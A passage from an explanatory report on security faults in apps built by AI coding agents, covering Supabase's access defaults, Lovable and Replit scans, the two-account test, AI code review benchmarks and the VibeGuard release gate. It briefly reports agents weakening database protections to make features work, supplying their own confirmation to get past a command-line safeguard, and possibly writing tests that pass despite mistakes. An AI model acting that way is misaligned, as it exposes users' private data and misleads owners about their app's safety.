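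The replay provides little evidence on explicitly unsafe instructions because it included only four such tasks, or 12 runs per condition. The fault returned in one baseline run, in three with the production-ready request and in eight with the weakest model. Deng and colleagues suggest that asking for production-ready code may lead an agent to add requirements the user forgot, but not to override an unsafe one the user stated. That is plausible, but a difference of two runs can't establish it. Testing it would take many more tasks in which the user explicitly asks for the unsafe design.

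## Safer defaults and automatic scans on the platforms

If a platform keeps every new table closed until somebody opens it, an agent that forgets an access rule does little harm because the data stays private. The agent doesn't have to notice the risk or prioritize it over a working demo. Supabase moved its defaults in this direction in 2026. Lovable and Replit have put more effort into scans, which look for the mistake after the agent has made it and mostly leave the user to act on the results.

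### Supabase's defaults

Until 2026, Supabase's safest default, which turns on RLS, applied only to tables created in its dashboard. Agents normally create tables by command, so their tables did not get RLS by default, but automatic grants still exposed them to the Data API.

In a January review of its security work, Supabase (2026) lists several additions from 2025 that narrow this gap. Owners can install, with one click, a trigger that switches RLS on for every new table, whichever tool creates it. Supabase also emails owners about tables without RLS. Its Security Advisor checks databases for missing RLS, rules that could be stricter, and exposed columns of sensitive data, and agents can run it too. These measures depend on someone paying attention, though. An owner who knows to install the trigger probably knows about RLS already, and a warning email may reach a beginner who has never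 heard of it. Supabase handles leaked keys more automatically. It cancels a secret key of the newer type as soon as it learns that the key has appeared in a public GitHub repository.

The larger change came on 28 April, when Supabase (2026) announced that it would stop opening new tables to the Data API automatically. Under the new default, someone has to grant a role permission to use each new table. Supabase explained that a person used to review each change and switch on RLS, but agents and scripts now create many tables that nobody reviews. It rolled out the new default to new projects over a few weeks from 30 May and planned to apply it to existing projects on 30 October.

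It is less clear whether the October step happened on time. Ten days before the date, Firerun still expected it in its trade report *Supabase Cuts Default Data API Access on All Projects Oct. 30* (2026). Abbi Labs' *Supabase RLS policy checker*, dated 1 November, refers to the change as already made, but may have relied on the announced date. On 11 November, Supabase's guide still listed the automatic grants for existing projects and said the company "is changing" the default. The guide may have been out of date, or the step may have been delayed. Owners can check their own project by running a query, provided in the same guide, that lists the permissions new tables receive.

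Existing tables keep their permissions either way, so an open table stays open until its owner restricts access. The change therefore can't fix the databases that UpGuard found in September.

### After the agent forgets

If an agent creates the private notes table by command in a new project and does nothing else, RLS is off, as before, but no role has a grant on the table. PostgreSQL therefore refuses every request through the Data API, including user A's, and no notes leak while the agent finds the problem. The page gets an explicit error, whereas RLS without a rule would return an empty result and no error.

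The agent then has to get the page working. The error includes a hint with the exact command for granting the missing permission, and Supabase says this lets an agent correct itself. Supabase also tells developers to treat the grant, RLS and the access rules as one unit, but the hint covers only the grant. If an agent runs the command and reloads the page, the notes will appear even though RLS is still off. This is a real risk, because agents in the replay experiment often weakened a protection to make a feature work.

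Even so, the notes would be less exposed than under the old default. The hint names the role that made the request and the permission it lacked, so if the page requests notes only after login, the agent will grant access to signed-in users. A stranger with only the public key still gets nothing, but anyone who signed up could read all three notes.

Supabase offers a set of instructions for agents, called a skill, that includes the grant step. It also advises platforms that create projects for their own customers to put the grant, RLS and the rules in the same script. On an app builder, the new default may matter less than the company's instructions to its agent, because if those instructions say to add a grant to every table, the agent will never trigger the error.

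The new default also leaves database functions open. According to Supabase's guide, every role can still call a new function because of a separate PostgreSQL default, and RLS does not apply to functions. If an agent wrote a "recent notes" function that ran with its creator's privileges, anyone could read the notes through it even if the table were closed.

A default in Supabase's command-line tool protects live projects from accidental changes. Releasebot's *Supabase Release Notes* reproduces the announcement of version 3, released on 2 November 2026. Database commands now act on a copy on the developer's machine unless the developer or agent specifies the hosted project, and changes to a hosted project need confirmation. An agent can supply that confirmation itself by adding an option to the command, so the safeguards are better at preventing accidents than bad decisions.

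*Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance* (Knight, 2026) reports that agents create about 60% of the databases on Supabase. The figure presumably comes from the company, since it accompanies an interview with two Supabase executives, but neither is quoted giving it. If it is roughly right, Supabase can't rely on a person seeing its warnings. Interpreting UpGuard's scan would still require knowing what share of all the live sites agents built. Harold Giménez, who runs product and technology at Supabase, said in the interview that agents start short-lived workloads and may abandon them, so many of these databases may never hold anyone's data.

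### Lovable's two sets of checks

Lovable (2026) announced a new security system on 1 June, with a scan that runs automatically before publication. Lovable now has two sets of checks, which it called the Quick scan and the Deep scan in November 2026 and had renamed automatic checks and advanced checks by early December.

The automatic checks take seconds and run when the user opens the publishing dialog. They cover the database's rules and settings, third-party packages with known vulnerabilities, and any tools the app lets AI assistants use without a login. According to Lovable, they flag a table without RLS and also a rule that gives everyone access, which the 2025 scanner would have accepted.

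According to Lovable's *Security view*, the advanced checks read all the app's code, which usually takes 3 to 13 minutes. They look for leaked keys, data that the wrong people can read, and functions that anyone can trigger. They also compare the server code with the database's ownership rules, and check that administrator functions test the user's role and not just the login. This covers the kind of fault that Deng and colleagues found most often.

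However, the user normally has to start the advanced checks. Enterprise customers can schedule them, and asking the agent for a security review in the chat also starts them. Otherwise, they run automatically only for apps that offer tools to AI assistants without requiring a login. The checks are free, but a builder who doesn't know what authorization is has little reason to run a second scan after the first one found nothing.

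Lovable usually lets users publish an app with unresolved findings, which the publishing dialog shows on one line. If the app uses Lovable's built-in backend and has unresolved critical findings, a second dialog lets the user ask the agent to fix them or publish anyway. Workspace administrators can block publication until someone resolves the critical findings, and this setting is on by default in new Enterprise workspaces. Beginners therefore get the more lenient default, although they are less likely than Enterprise customers to have someone who understands the findings.

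There is a reasonable case for leniency, because some data, such as an events calendar, is meant to be public, and a scanner can't always distinguish it from private data such as a client list. Lovable lets users dismiss a finding with a reason such as "This is intended". Asking for that reason before publication would be a sensible compromise, since it would take the calendar's owner a few seconds and make the client list's owner at least consider whether the list should be public.

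The severity labels depend partly on who can open the app. If an owner restricts an app to their workspace, the advanced checks downgrade some critical findings to warnings, as long as only signed-in users can reach the code. If the owner later makes the app public, the labels stay the same until someone reruns the checks. An owner who skips that step could publish a serious fault labeled as a warning, which doesn't trigger the block.

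### Replit's scans and the visibility of apps

Replit offers a scan similar to Lovable's advanced checks. According to Replit's *Agent security scans*, the company's Security Agent maps the app's functions and data flows, lists likely threats, runs conventional code scanners, and then judges each finding in the context of the app. The user starts the scan, which can take up to 15 minutes and is available only on paid plans.

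Replit can also email users about new vulnerabilities at or above a severity they choose. According to Replit's *Project Security Center*, the agent may prepare a repair in advance, which Replit bills like the agent's other work. The live app remains vulnerable until a person applies the repair and publishes the app again.

App builders also set a default for who can open an app, and some have made it public. Private visibility would have kept many of the internal tools that Red Access found off the open web, without any action by the agent. Private apps still need access rules. Restricting the page makes the public key harder for a stranger to find, but anyone who has the key, including every colleague who can load the page, can still access an open database.

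### Which check catches the open notes

The notes app shows how differently these measures handle similar mistakes. The table assumes a new Supabase project, and the agent goes one step further in each row.

| What the agent did | Supabase's new default | Lovable's automatic checks | Lovable's advanced checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created the table and nothing else | Keeps everyone out | Should flag the missing RLS | Rerun the automatic checks if they are out of date |
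| Added a grant but left RLS off | No longer protects the notes | Should flag the missing RLS | Same |
| Switched RLS on with a rule that admits everyone | No longer protects the notes | Should flag the rule | Same |
| Limited that rule to signed-in users | Keeps signed-out visitors out if they have no grant | Not among the faults that Lovable lists | May flag it |
| Wrote the correct owner rule, but also a server function that returns any note | Does not apply to the server function | Don't read the app's code | Should flag the function |

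The rule that gives all signed-in users access is the hardest to catch automatically. It looks like a deliberate restriction, and it would be right for a company noticeboard. The advanced checks compare the server code with the database's rules, but here both may be equally permissive, so the checks would find no mismatch. A scanner would have to infer from the word "private", or from the owner column, that user A should not see user B's notes. An AI model reading the code could well do that, but Lovable publishes no detection rates.

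The gap also affects repairs. With an optional Lovable setting, the agent fixes up to three findings, including common RLS mistakes, each time the user asks it to build something. An agent that tries to clear a missing-RLS warning by admitting everyone should now get a second warning. If it admits every signed-in user instead, the warning may disappear even though B can still read A's notes.

Supabase's Advisor should likewise catch missing RLS, and its check for rules that "could be more restrictive" may catch the always-true rule. That rule can be legitimate if it only allows reading, but it is much more suspicious if it lets anyone change or delete rows. Scanners outside the app have trouble detecting rules that allow such writes. Abbi Labs, which sells such a scanner, acknowledges that it can safely test only reads, and offers a free tool that covers writes by checking the rules themselves.

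### Who has to act

Lovable tells users in its documentation that they remain responsible for their app's security, and that the platform's checks cannot guarantee safety or replace a full review. The company took much the same position in the CVE dispute. Supabase also leaves each app's security to the customer.

In November 2026 Lovable's head of security raised the possibility of notifying the owners of faulty apps and suspending apps with serious faults. Both measures still appear to be proposals. Lovable's documentation from early December describes warnings inside Lovable, which the owner of an abandoned app won't see, but no procedure for suspending apps.

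Suspension would deal with apps whose owners do not act on a warning, as most did not after the 2024 Firebase scan. But it could take down a working business if a scanner flagged a table that was meant to be public, so Lovable would need to give owners notice and a way to object. Taking the page offline would not be enough if the owner runs the database separately at Supabase, because strangers who already have the public key could still read the data.

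The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also puts duties on owners. Whoever decides why and how an app uses personal data must report a breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, they must also tell the people affected. A company that only handles the data on the owner's behalf, as a hosting service usually does, must inform the owner without undue delay. Unauthorised access counts as a breach even if nobody publishes the data, so an email from a researcher who has read some records can start the 72 hours. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports to the authority only for high-risk breaches.

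### Measuring whether the changes work

The published scans can't show whether any of this has reduced exposure. Palmer's count and Moltbook's leak predate the main changes, Crissy Field's projects date from before and after them, and UpGuard tested databases of any age. Crissy Field could get closer to an answer by splitting its sample by the date each project first went live. But models also improved over those months, so a lower rate in the later group might come from better agents.

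Supabase could avoid that problem by using its staggered rollout. From about July to the end of October, new projects had the new default while most existing projects still had the old one, and people used the same models on both. Supabase could compare the tables that agents created in each group during those months. Older projects differ from new ones in other ways, so it should also measure how tables in young and old projects differed before 30 May and subtract that difference. It could do this from the grants, RLS settings and rules, without reading anyone's data.

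The sample needn't be large. If 5% of projects under the old default had a wrongly open table, and the new default halved that share, about 900 projects in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Projects are a better unit than tables, because an agent that leaves one table open will often leave others in the same project open too. Judging which tables are wrongly open would still take some manual work.

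An outside scan would probably exaggerate the improvement, because most scans test only anonymous access, and the new default is more likely to block anonymous visitors than other signed-in users. Outsiders also see less than before. According to Supabase's changelog, the older public keys on all projects would stop retrieving a description of the database, which listed its tables, on 8 April 2026. A scanner that relied on that list would find fewer open tables afterwards even if just as many existed. A fair comparison needs the same list of tables for both periods and a test account that owns none of the data.

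Lovable could learn more from its own records, which presumably show how many apps reach the publishing dialog with critical findings, how many users publish anyway, and whether the same fault is still there a week later. To measure what blocking adds, it could turn the block on for a random half of new free accounts, then test the apps from both halves with two ordinary users. It should also count abandoned apps, because a block could reduce leaks mainly by driving builders away before their apps go live.

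## Tests and reviews that find missing authorization

Platform scans mostly rely on the app's owner to act on the results, and they can miss a rule that admits every signed-in user. The owner, or an employer whose staff build such apps, can also run other checks. The faults a check can find depend largely on whether it only reads the code or sends requests to the running app.

### Scanning for keys and bad patterns

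Secret scanners such as GitLeaks and TruffleHog search text for strings that look like credentials. They run automatically but find only one of the four faults, leaked secret keys. They recognise known formats, so they can miss an unusual or disguised credential and can flag a fake one in a test file. A scanner that doesn't read the contents of Supabase's older keys will flag both the public and the secret kind or ignore both.

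Xie (2026) points out in *VibeGuard* that these scanners don't account for what will end up in the published package. A build can copy a secret key from a private settings file into the page's code, so owners should scan the finished page as well as the repository and its history.

Static analysis checks code against prewritten rules without running it. This works well for injection flaws, which look much the same in every app. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) explains why authorization is different. Each app has its own policy on who may read what, so nobody can write the rule in advance. Also, a tool that can't tell whether other code has already restricted the user has to flag either every line that fetches a note by its number or none of them.

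Duarte and colleagues collected 30 published access-control flaws from 25 open-source web apps. CodeQL and Semgrep, two widely used static analysers, found none of the flaws. Semgrep produced 6,398 warnings on the vulnerable versions, and only 66 of those even concerned the affected files or endpoints.

*Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared 69 endpoints before and after a fix. Averaged over the projects, Semgrep flagged 17.1% of the vulnerable versions and 16.2% of the repaired ones, so its warnings barely distinguished the two. CodeQL flagged nothing, but its only query for this kind of fault is for C#, which the test didn't include.

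Static tools can do poorly on AI-written code more generally. Ong and Vikati ran four scanners, two of which check only third-party packages, on the output of 12 agent sessions. The scanners reported nothing, although none of the sessions had produced rate limiting. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026), human reviewers judged 61% of the AI-written samples secure. CodeQL's verdicts matched theirs on 61% of the samples, the same rate a tool would have achieved by passing every sample.

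### The two-account test

The app's owner can check whether the private notes are private by trying to read them as someone else. The owner creates two ordinary accounts, A and B, preferably in a test copy of the app with the same access rules, and saves a note as A. They then try to read and change the note, first without logging in and then as B. All four attempts should fail.

The test has to send its requests directly to the backend, not through the page. After each attempted change, A should check that the text is still the same. The test should also confirm that A can read and edit the note. Otherwise, a table with row-level security (RLS) on and no access rule would pass, even though the app doesn't work.

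This table assumes Supabase's older automatic grants and rules that cover both reading and changing notes:

| State of the notes table | On/off check of RLS | Anonymous visitor | User B | Two-account test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLS off | Warns | Reads and changes the note | Reads and changes the note | Fails |
| RLS on, no access rule | Passes | Gets nothing | Gets nothing | Fails, because A gets nothing either |
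| RLS on, rule admits everyone | Passes | Reads and changes the note | Reads and changes the note | Fails |
| RLS on, rule admits signed-in users | Passes | Gets nothing | Reads and changes the note | Fails |
| RLS on, rule compares owner with current user | Passes | Gets nothing | Gets nothing | Passes |

The on/off check passes four of the five states, but only one of those four is correct. The check only reads a setting. The two-account test shows what the database returns, so it also catches an old rule that still admits everyone because it was left in place alongside the correct one.

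Checks that exist but don't work are common in real software. Yang, Kang and colleagues found 112 previously unknown access-control flaws in 44 of 57 popular open-source apps. They confirmed each flaw with a working attack on their own copy of the app, using two accounts with the lowest privileges the attack needed. The code checked the wrong thing in 41 cases and had no check in 40.

In one of the apps, the code checks whether a user may delete an access token, a credential that other programs use to connect. The check relies on a description of the token, but the code fills in that description with the current user's ID, so the token always appears to belong to whoever is asking. A language model that read this code cited the check as a real restriction. In a test with two accounts, A and B, B would try to delete A's token and succeed.

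The 112 cases don't give a detection rate for the test, because the researchers already knew where to look. In 12 of them, the attacker could choose whose identity the app checked, which a simple test might not cover. A simple test also might not include a step where B edits a moderator flag in their own profile before trying to read A's note.

The test also covers only what its author lists, so it should include every table, view and function that handles private data. The owner should rerun it whenever the agent changes the app. An agent can write the test, but the owner should state the expected results, because an agent that wrongly assumes notes are shared could write a test that passes despite the mistake. Larger apps take more work because the tester needs an account for each role and a way to put the app into the state where each check applies.

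An outside scan of the live app usually performs only the anonymous part of this test. It can find an app with no login, a table open to anonymous users, or a powerful key in the page's code. But it will miss a rule that gives every signed-in user access to everyone's data, and it can't safely test writes. The app's owner can remove both limits by giving the scanner two test accounts and a record it may alter.

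### Review by a second AI system

An AI reviewer can infer from the code what an app is supposed to protect, which a fixed rule can't do. AI agents did most of the searching in the audit of 200 apps, so they can find authorization faults, but how many they find depends heavily on how someone directs them.

Duarte and colleagues used an agent running MiniMax-2.5 to audit each vulnerable project as a whole. It found 3 of the 30 known flaws. The agent could take up to 200 turns but used 59 on average, and in 24 of the 30 runs it stopped because it considered the job finished.

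Their own system, ABSENTIA, uses the same model but first lists the app's endpoints and assigns each one to a separate agent. The agent writes down what the endpoint must guarantee, such as "only a note's owner can read it." It then looks for the code that enforces the guarantee and tries to describe a request that would violate it. ABSENTIA found 19 of the 30 flaws, and for 17 of those it correctly stopped reporting the flaw in the repaired version.

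Most of the improvement came from going through the endpoints one at a time. A version without the guarantee step still found 18 flaws, but it averaged 119 reports per project instead of 77. Even 77 is a lot to read, and many are false alarms. A second AI model confirmed 51% of a sample of ABSENTIA's reports, and a security researcher on the team confirmed 42% of a smaller sample.

The median run cost $44 on large projects with a median of 220 endpoints, or about 20 cents per endpoint. At that rate, a run on a small app with 20 endpoints would cost about $4, which is probably much less than the reader's time is worth.

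Agents do much better when someone tells them which endpoint to check. Yang, Kang and colleagues asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex about one endpoint at a time. Claude Code flagged 91.9% of the vulnerable versions and 12.3% of the repaired ones, while Codex flagged 97.1% and 22.9%. Both ran on a DeepSeek model, so the figures are evidence about the agent software, not Anthropic's or OpenAI's models. Claude Code took a median of just under three minutes per endpoint and cost 0.19 yuan, about three US cents.

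These agents also caught most repairs that only looked correct. The researchers altered the repaired code so that the original attack worked again, for example by keeping the check but ignoring its result. Claude Code flagged 27 of 31 such versions and Codex flagged 30. An owner can get some of this benefit by having an agent list every endpoint, table and function, then review them one by one.

### The tools from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

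According to Anthropic's *Claude Security*, the company's review product of the same name catches broken access control that pattern-matching scanners miss. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* adds that the product validates each finding in several stages and attaches a confidence rating.

The most detailed figures on it come from a competitor, in Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026). Semgrep tested several tools on open-source projects where its researchers had already established which flaws existed:

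| Tool | Known flaws found | Reports that were real | Cost per real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Security with Opus 4.8 | 12.2% | 63.6% | $72.55 |
| Opus 4.8 with a detailed prompt | 12.6% | 71.4% | $0.77 |
| GPT-5.5 with a detailed prompt | 9.2% | 68.8% | $0.68 |
| Semgrep's product with Opus 4.8 | 43.5% | 69.4% | $0.62 |

Semgrep designed the test and sells the winning product, which is a good reason to distrust the size of its lead. But its explanation for the lead matches the ABSENTIA result. The product uses ordinary program analysis to list the endpoints and then gives them to the model one at a time, whereas a model that has to find the endpoints itself may miss up to 90% of them. The figures date from June 2026, and Anthropic has since released stronger models.

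False alarms seem to have become less common. In Semgrep's *Can LLMs Detect IDORs?* (2025), Claude Code and Codex searched for missing ownership checks with simple prompts and reported 15 real flaws and 93 false alarms. About 14% of their reports were correct, compared with 64% to 71% in the 2026 test, although the two tests used different prompts and probably different sets of flaws.

OpenAI's equivalent is Codex Security. *Codex Security now in research preview* reports that false positives fell by more than half during the trial period, but it doesn't give the starting rate, so the new one could be 40% or 5%. It also says that critical issues appeared in under 0.1% of 1.2 million scanned commits, which OpenAI presents as a sign of low noise. Without knowing how many critical flaws the commits contained, nobody can tell whether the tool was accurate or missed most of them.

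Yang, Yang and colleagues tested AI code review tools in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), using 265 real code changes, nearly all of which had introduced a security flaw. GPT-5.6 Sol found 55.8% of the flaws when run in the ordinary Codex agent, but only 47.5% when run in Codex Security, which cost about five times as much. The drop came mostly from cases where Codex Security reported nothing. Anthropic's Defending Code harness, which is separate from Claude Security, raised Claude Opus 5.5's detection rate by 7.7 percentage points at about ten times the cost. All the changes were to systems software written in C, C++ and Rust, so the results are only weak evidence about web authorization.

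The scoring method can also make a large difference to a tool's score. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026), which presents a benchmark from the security vendor Snyk, found that Codex Security often identifies the right function but reports a line just above the flaw. Its score rises steeply if graders accept a nearby line.

Google opened its CodeMender tool to customers as a preview in July 2026. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel (2026), in *Now in preview*, explain that it verifies a finding by building an attack and running it in an isolated environment that the customer controls. This should reduce false alarms for flaws with an obvious effect, such as a crash. The test is less conclusive for data access, because reading user A's note proves a fault only if the tool can establish that the note was private. The announcement includes quotes from satisfied customers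 but no detection rate.

### Whether a reviewer shares the author's blind spots

Having another company's model review the app is a sensible precaution, but it may help less than one would hope. In the test on 265 code changes, eight models from five companies all missed the same 23 flaws. If their misses had been independent, the expected number of flaws missed by all eight would have been well under one.

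Some of those flaws may be hard for any reviewer to find, including a human. But not all the misses were due to fixed limits of the models. Opus 5.5, one of the eight, found six of the 22 missed flaws for which it completed a review in the Defending Code harness.

Duarte and colleagues also found that changing the procedure mattered more than changing the model. Reviewing the endpoints one at a time raised detections from 3 to 18. When they later replaced MiniMax-2.5 with the more capable Claude Sonnet 5 for the 27 flaws whose endpoints ABSENTIA had listed, detections rose from 19 to 22, but repeated runs with the same model can differ by that much.

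Having the same model review its own code can therefore be useful, particularly in a fresh session and with a specific question. Coding agents often recognised their own memory errors when asked about bugs afterwards. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, specific self-criticism led to secure code in 64% of cases, compared with 56% for general self-criticism. For the notes app, asking whether user B can read or change user A's note would be better than asking for a security review.

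None of these studies isolates the effect of having the same model write and review the code. Researchers could measure this by having several models build the same apps, having each model review all of them, and comparing how often each misses faults in its own code and in other models' code.

Using a different model for review also doesn't help if neither author nor reviewer knows what the owner wants. The reviewer may be able to infer this from other parts of the code. In a plugin for the workplace chat program Mattermost, users needed to own a comment to edit or delete it, but the function for restoring a deleted comment didn't check ownership. Yang, Kang and colleagues found the fault by comparing the functions, and Mattermost confirmed it. A new app may have no similar functions to compare, so the owner should give the reviewer a short list of who may read and change each kind of data.

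### Human review and penetration testing

A human reviewer can read the code endpoint by endpoint, while a penetration tester attacks the running app with the owner's permission. Both can look for all four faults and ask the owner whether club members should see each other's phone numbers. The main limit is time, so a reviewer may skip a function, and a tester can try only some of the possible requests.

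It is difficult to measure how often tests and reviews find missing authorization. Projects accepted all 265 code changes in the benchmark before anyone reported the flaws, which shows that flaws get past review. The benchmark can't show how often this happens because it leaves out the flaws that reviewers stopped. Popular projects also have these flaws, and 74 of the 112 new access-control flaws were in projects with more than 20,000 GitHub stars.

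For a small app, an expert's time is probably best spent deciding who should see what and checking that the two-account test covers those rules. An app that holds medical records or passport scans also warrants a full penetration test, because a single missed function could expose everyone's data.

### VibeGuard and gates before release

A check helps only if somebody runs it and acts on the result. A release gate runs checks automatically and blocks the release if they fail. Xie built VibeGuard, a gate for AI-written software, after Anthropic accidentally published about 512,000 lines of Claude Code's source code in March 2026. A faulty packaging setup had included a debugging file containing the code in the public release.

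VibeGuard's five scanners look for hardcoded secrets, debugging files that contain source code, private files in the package, unsafe packaging settings, and risky outside packages. By default, VibeGuard blocks a release with any critical or high-severity finding, or more than five medium ones. A coding agent can also run it before suggesting publication.

Xie tested VibeGuard on eight small projects, seven with planted faults and one without. It detected every planted kind of fault and made the right decision on all eight projects. Of its 19 scored detections, 17 were correct (89.5%), and both false alarms concerned packaging settings. Xie acknowledges that these results are a best case because the faults were artificial and clear-cut. The perfect score for secrets is based on only two detections.

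None of the five scanners tests logins or access rules, so VibeGuard could approve the notes app with its database unprotected. A gate is still useful, because an owner could require the app to pass the two-account test before publication. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 142 studies, concludes that most defences rely on a model's judgment. A gate that uses the two-account test wouldn't rely on a model's judgment once someone has written down the expected results.

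In the table below, "measured" means a study counted what the check found, and "reasoned" means the entry follows from how the check works. Access rules here include authorization checks in server code.

| Check | No login | Missing or overly broad access rules | Leaked secret keys | Checks only in the browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret scanning | No (reasoned) | No (reasoned) | Known formats (reasoned) | No (reasoned) |
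| Static analysis | Rarely (reasoned) | 0 of 30 flaws (measured) | Some known formats (reasoned) | Rarely (reasoned) |
| On/off check of RLS | Only if RLS is off (reasoned) | Only if RLS is off (reasoned) | No (reasoned) | Only if RLS is off (reasoned) |
| Two-account test | Yes, as the anonymous visitor (reasoned) | Yes, for the data it covers (reasoned) | No (reasoned) | Yes, for the data it covers (reasoned) |
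| Outside scan without an account | Yes (reasoned) | Tables open to strangers (measured) | Keys in the page's code (measured) | Only if strangers can get the data (reasoned) |
| AI review | Probably (reasoned) | 3 of 30 flaws unguided, 19 guided (measured) | Probably (reasoned) | Probably (reasoned) |
| Human review or penetration test | Yes (reasoned) | Many, given enough time (reasoned) | Many, given enough time (reasoned) | Many, given enough time (reasoned) |
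| VibeGuard | No (reasoned) | No (reasoned) | Planted keys only (measured) | No (reasoned) |
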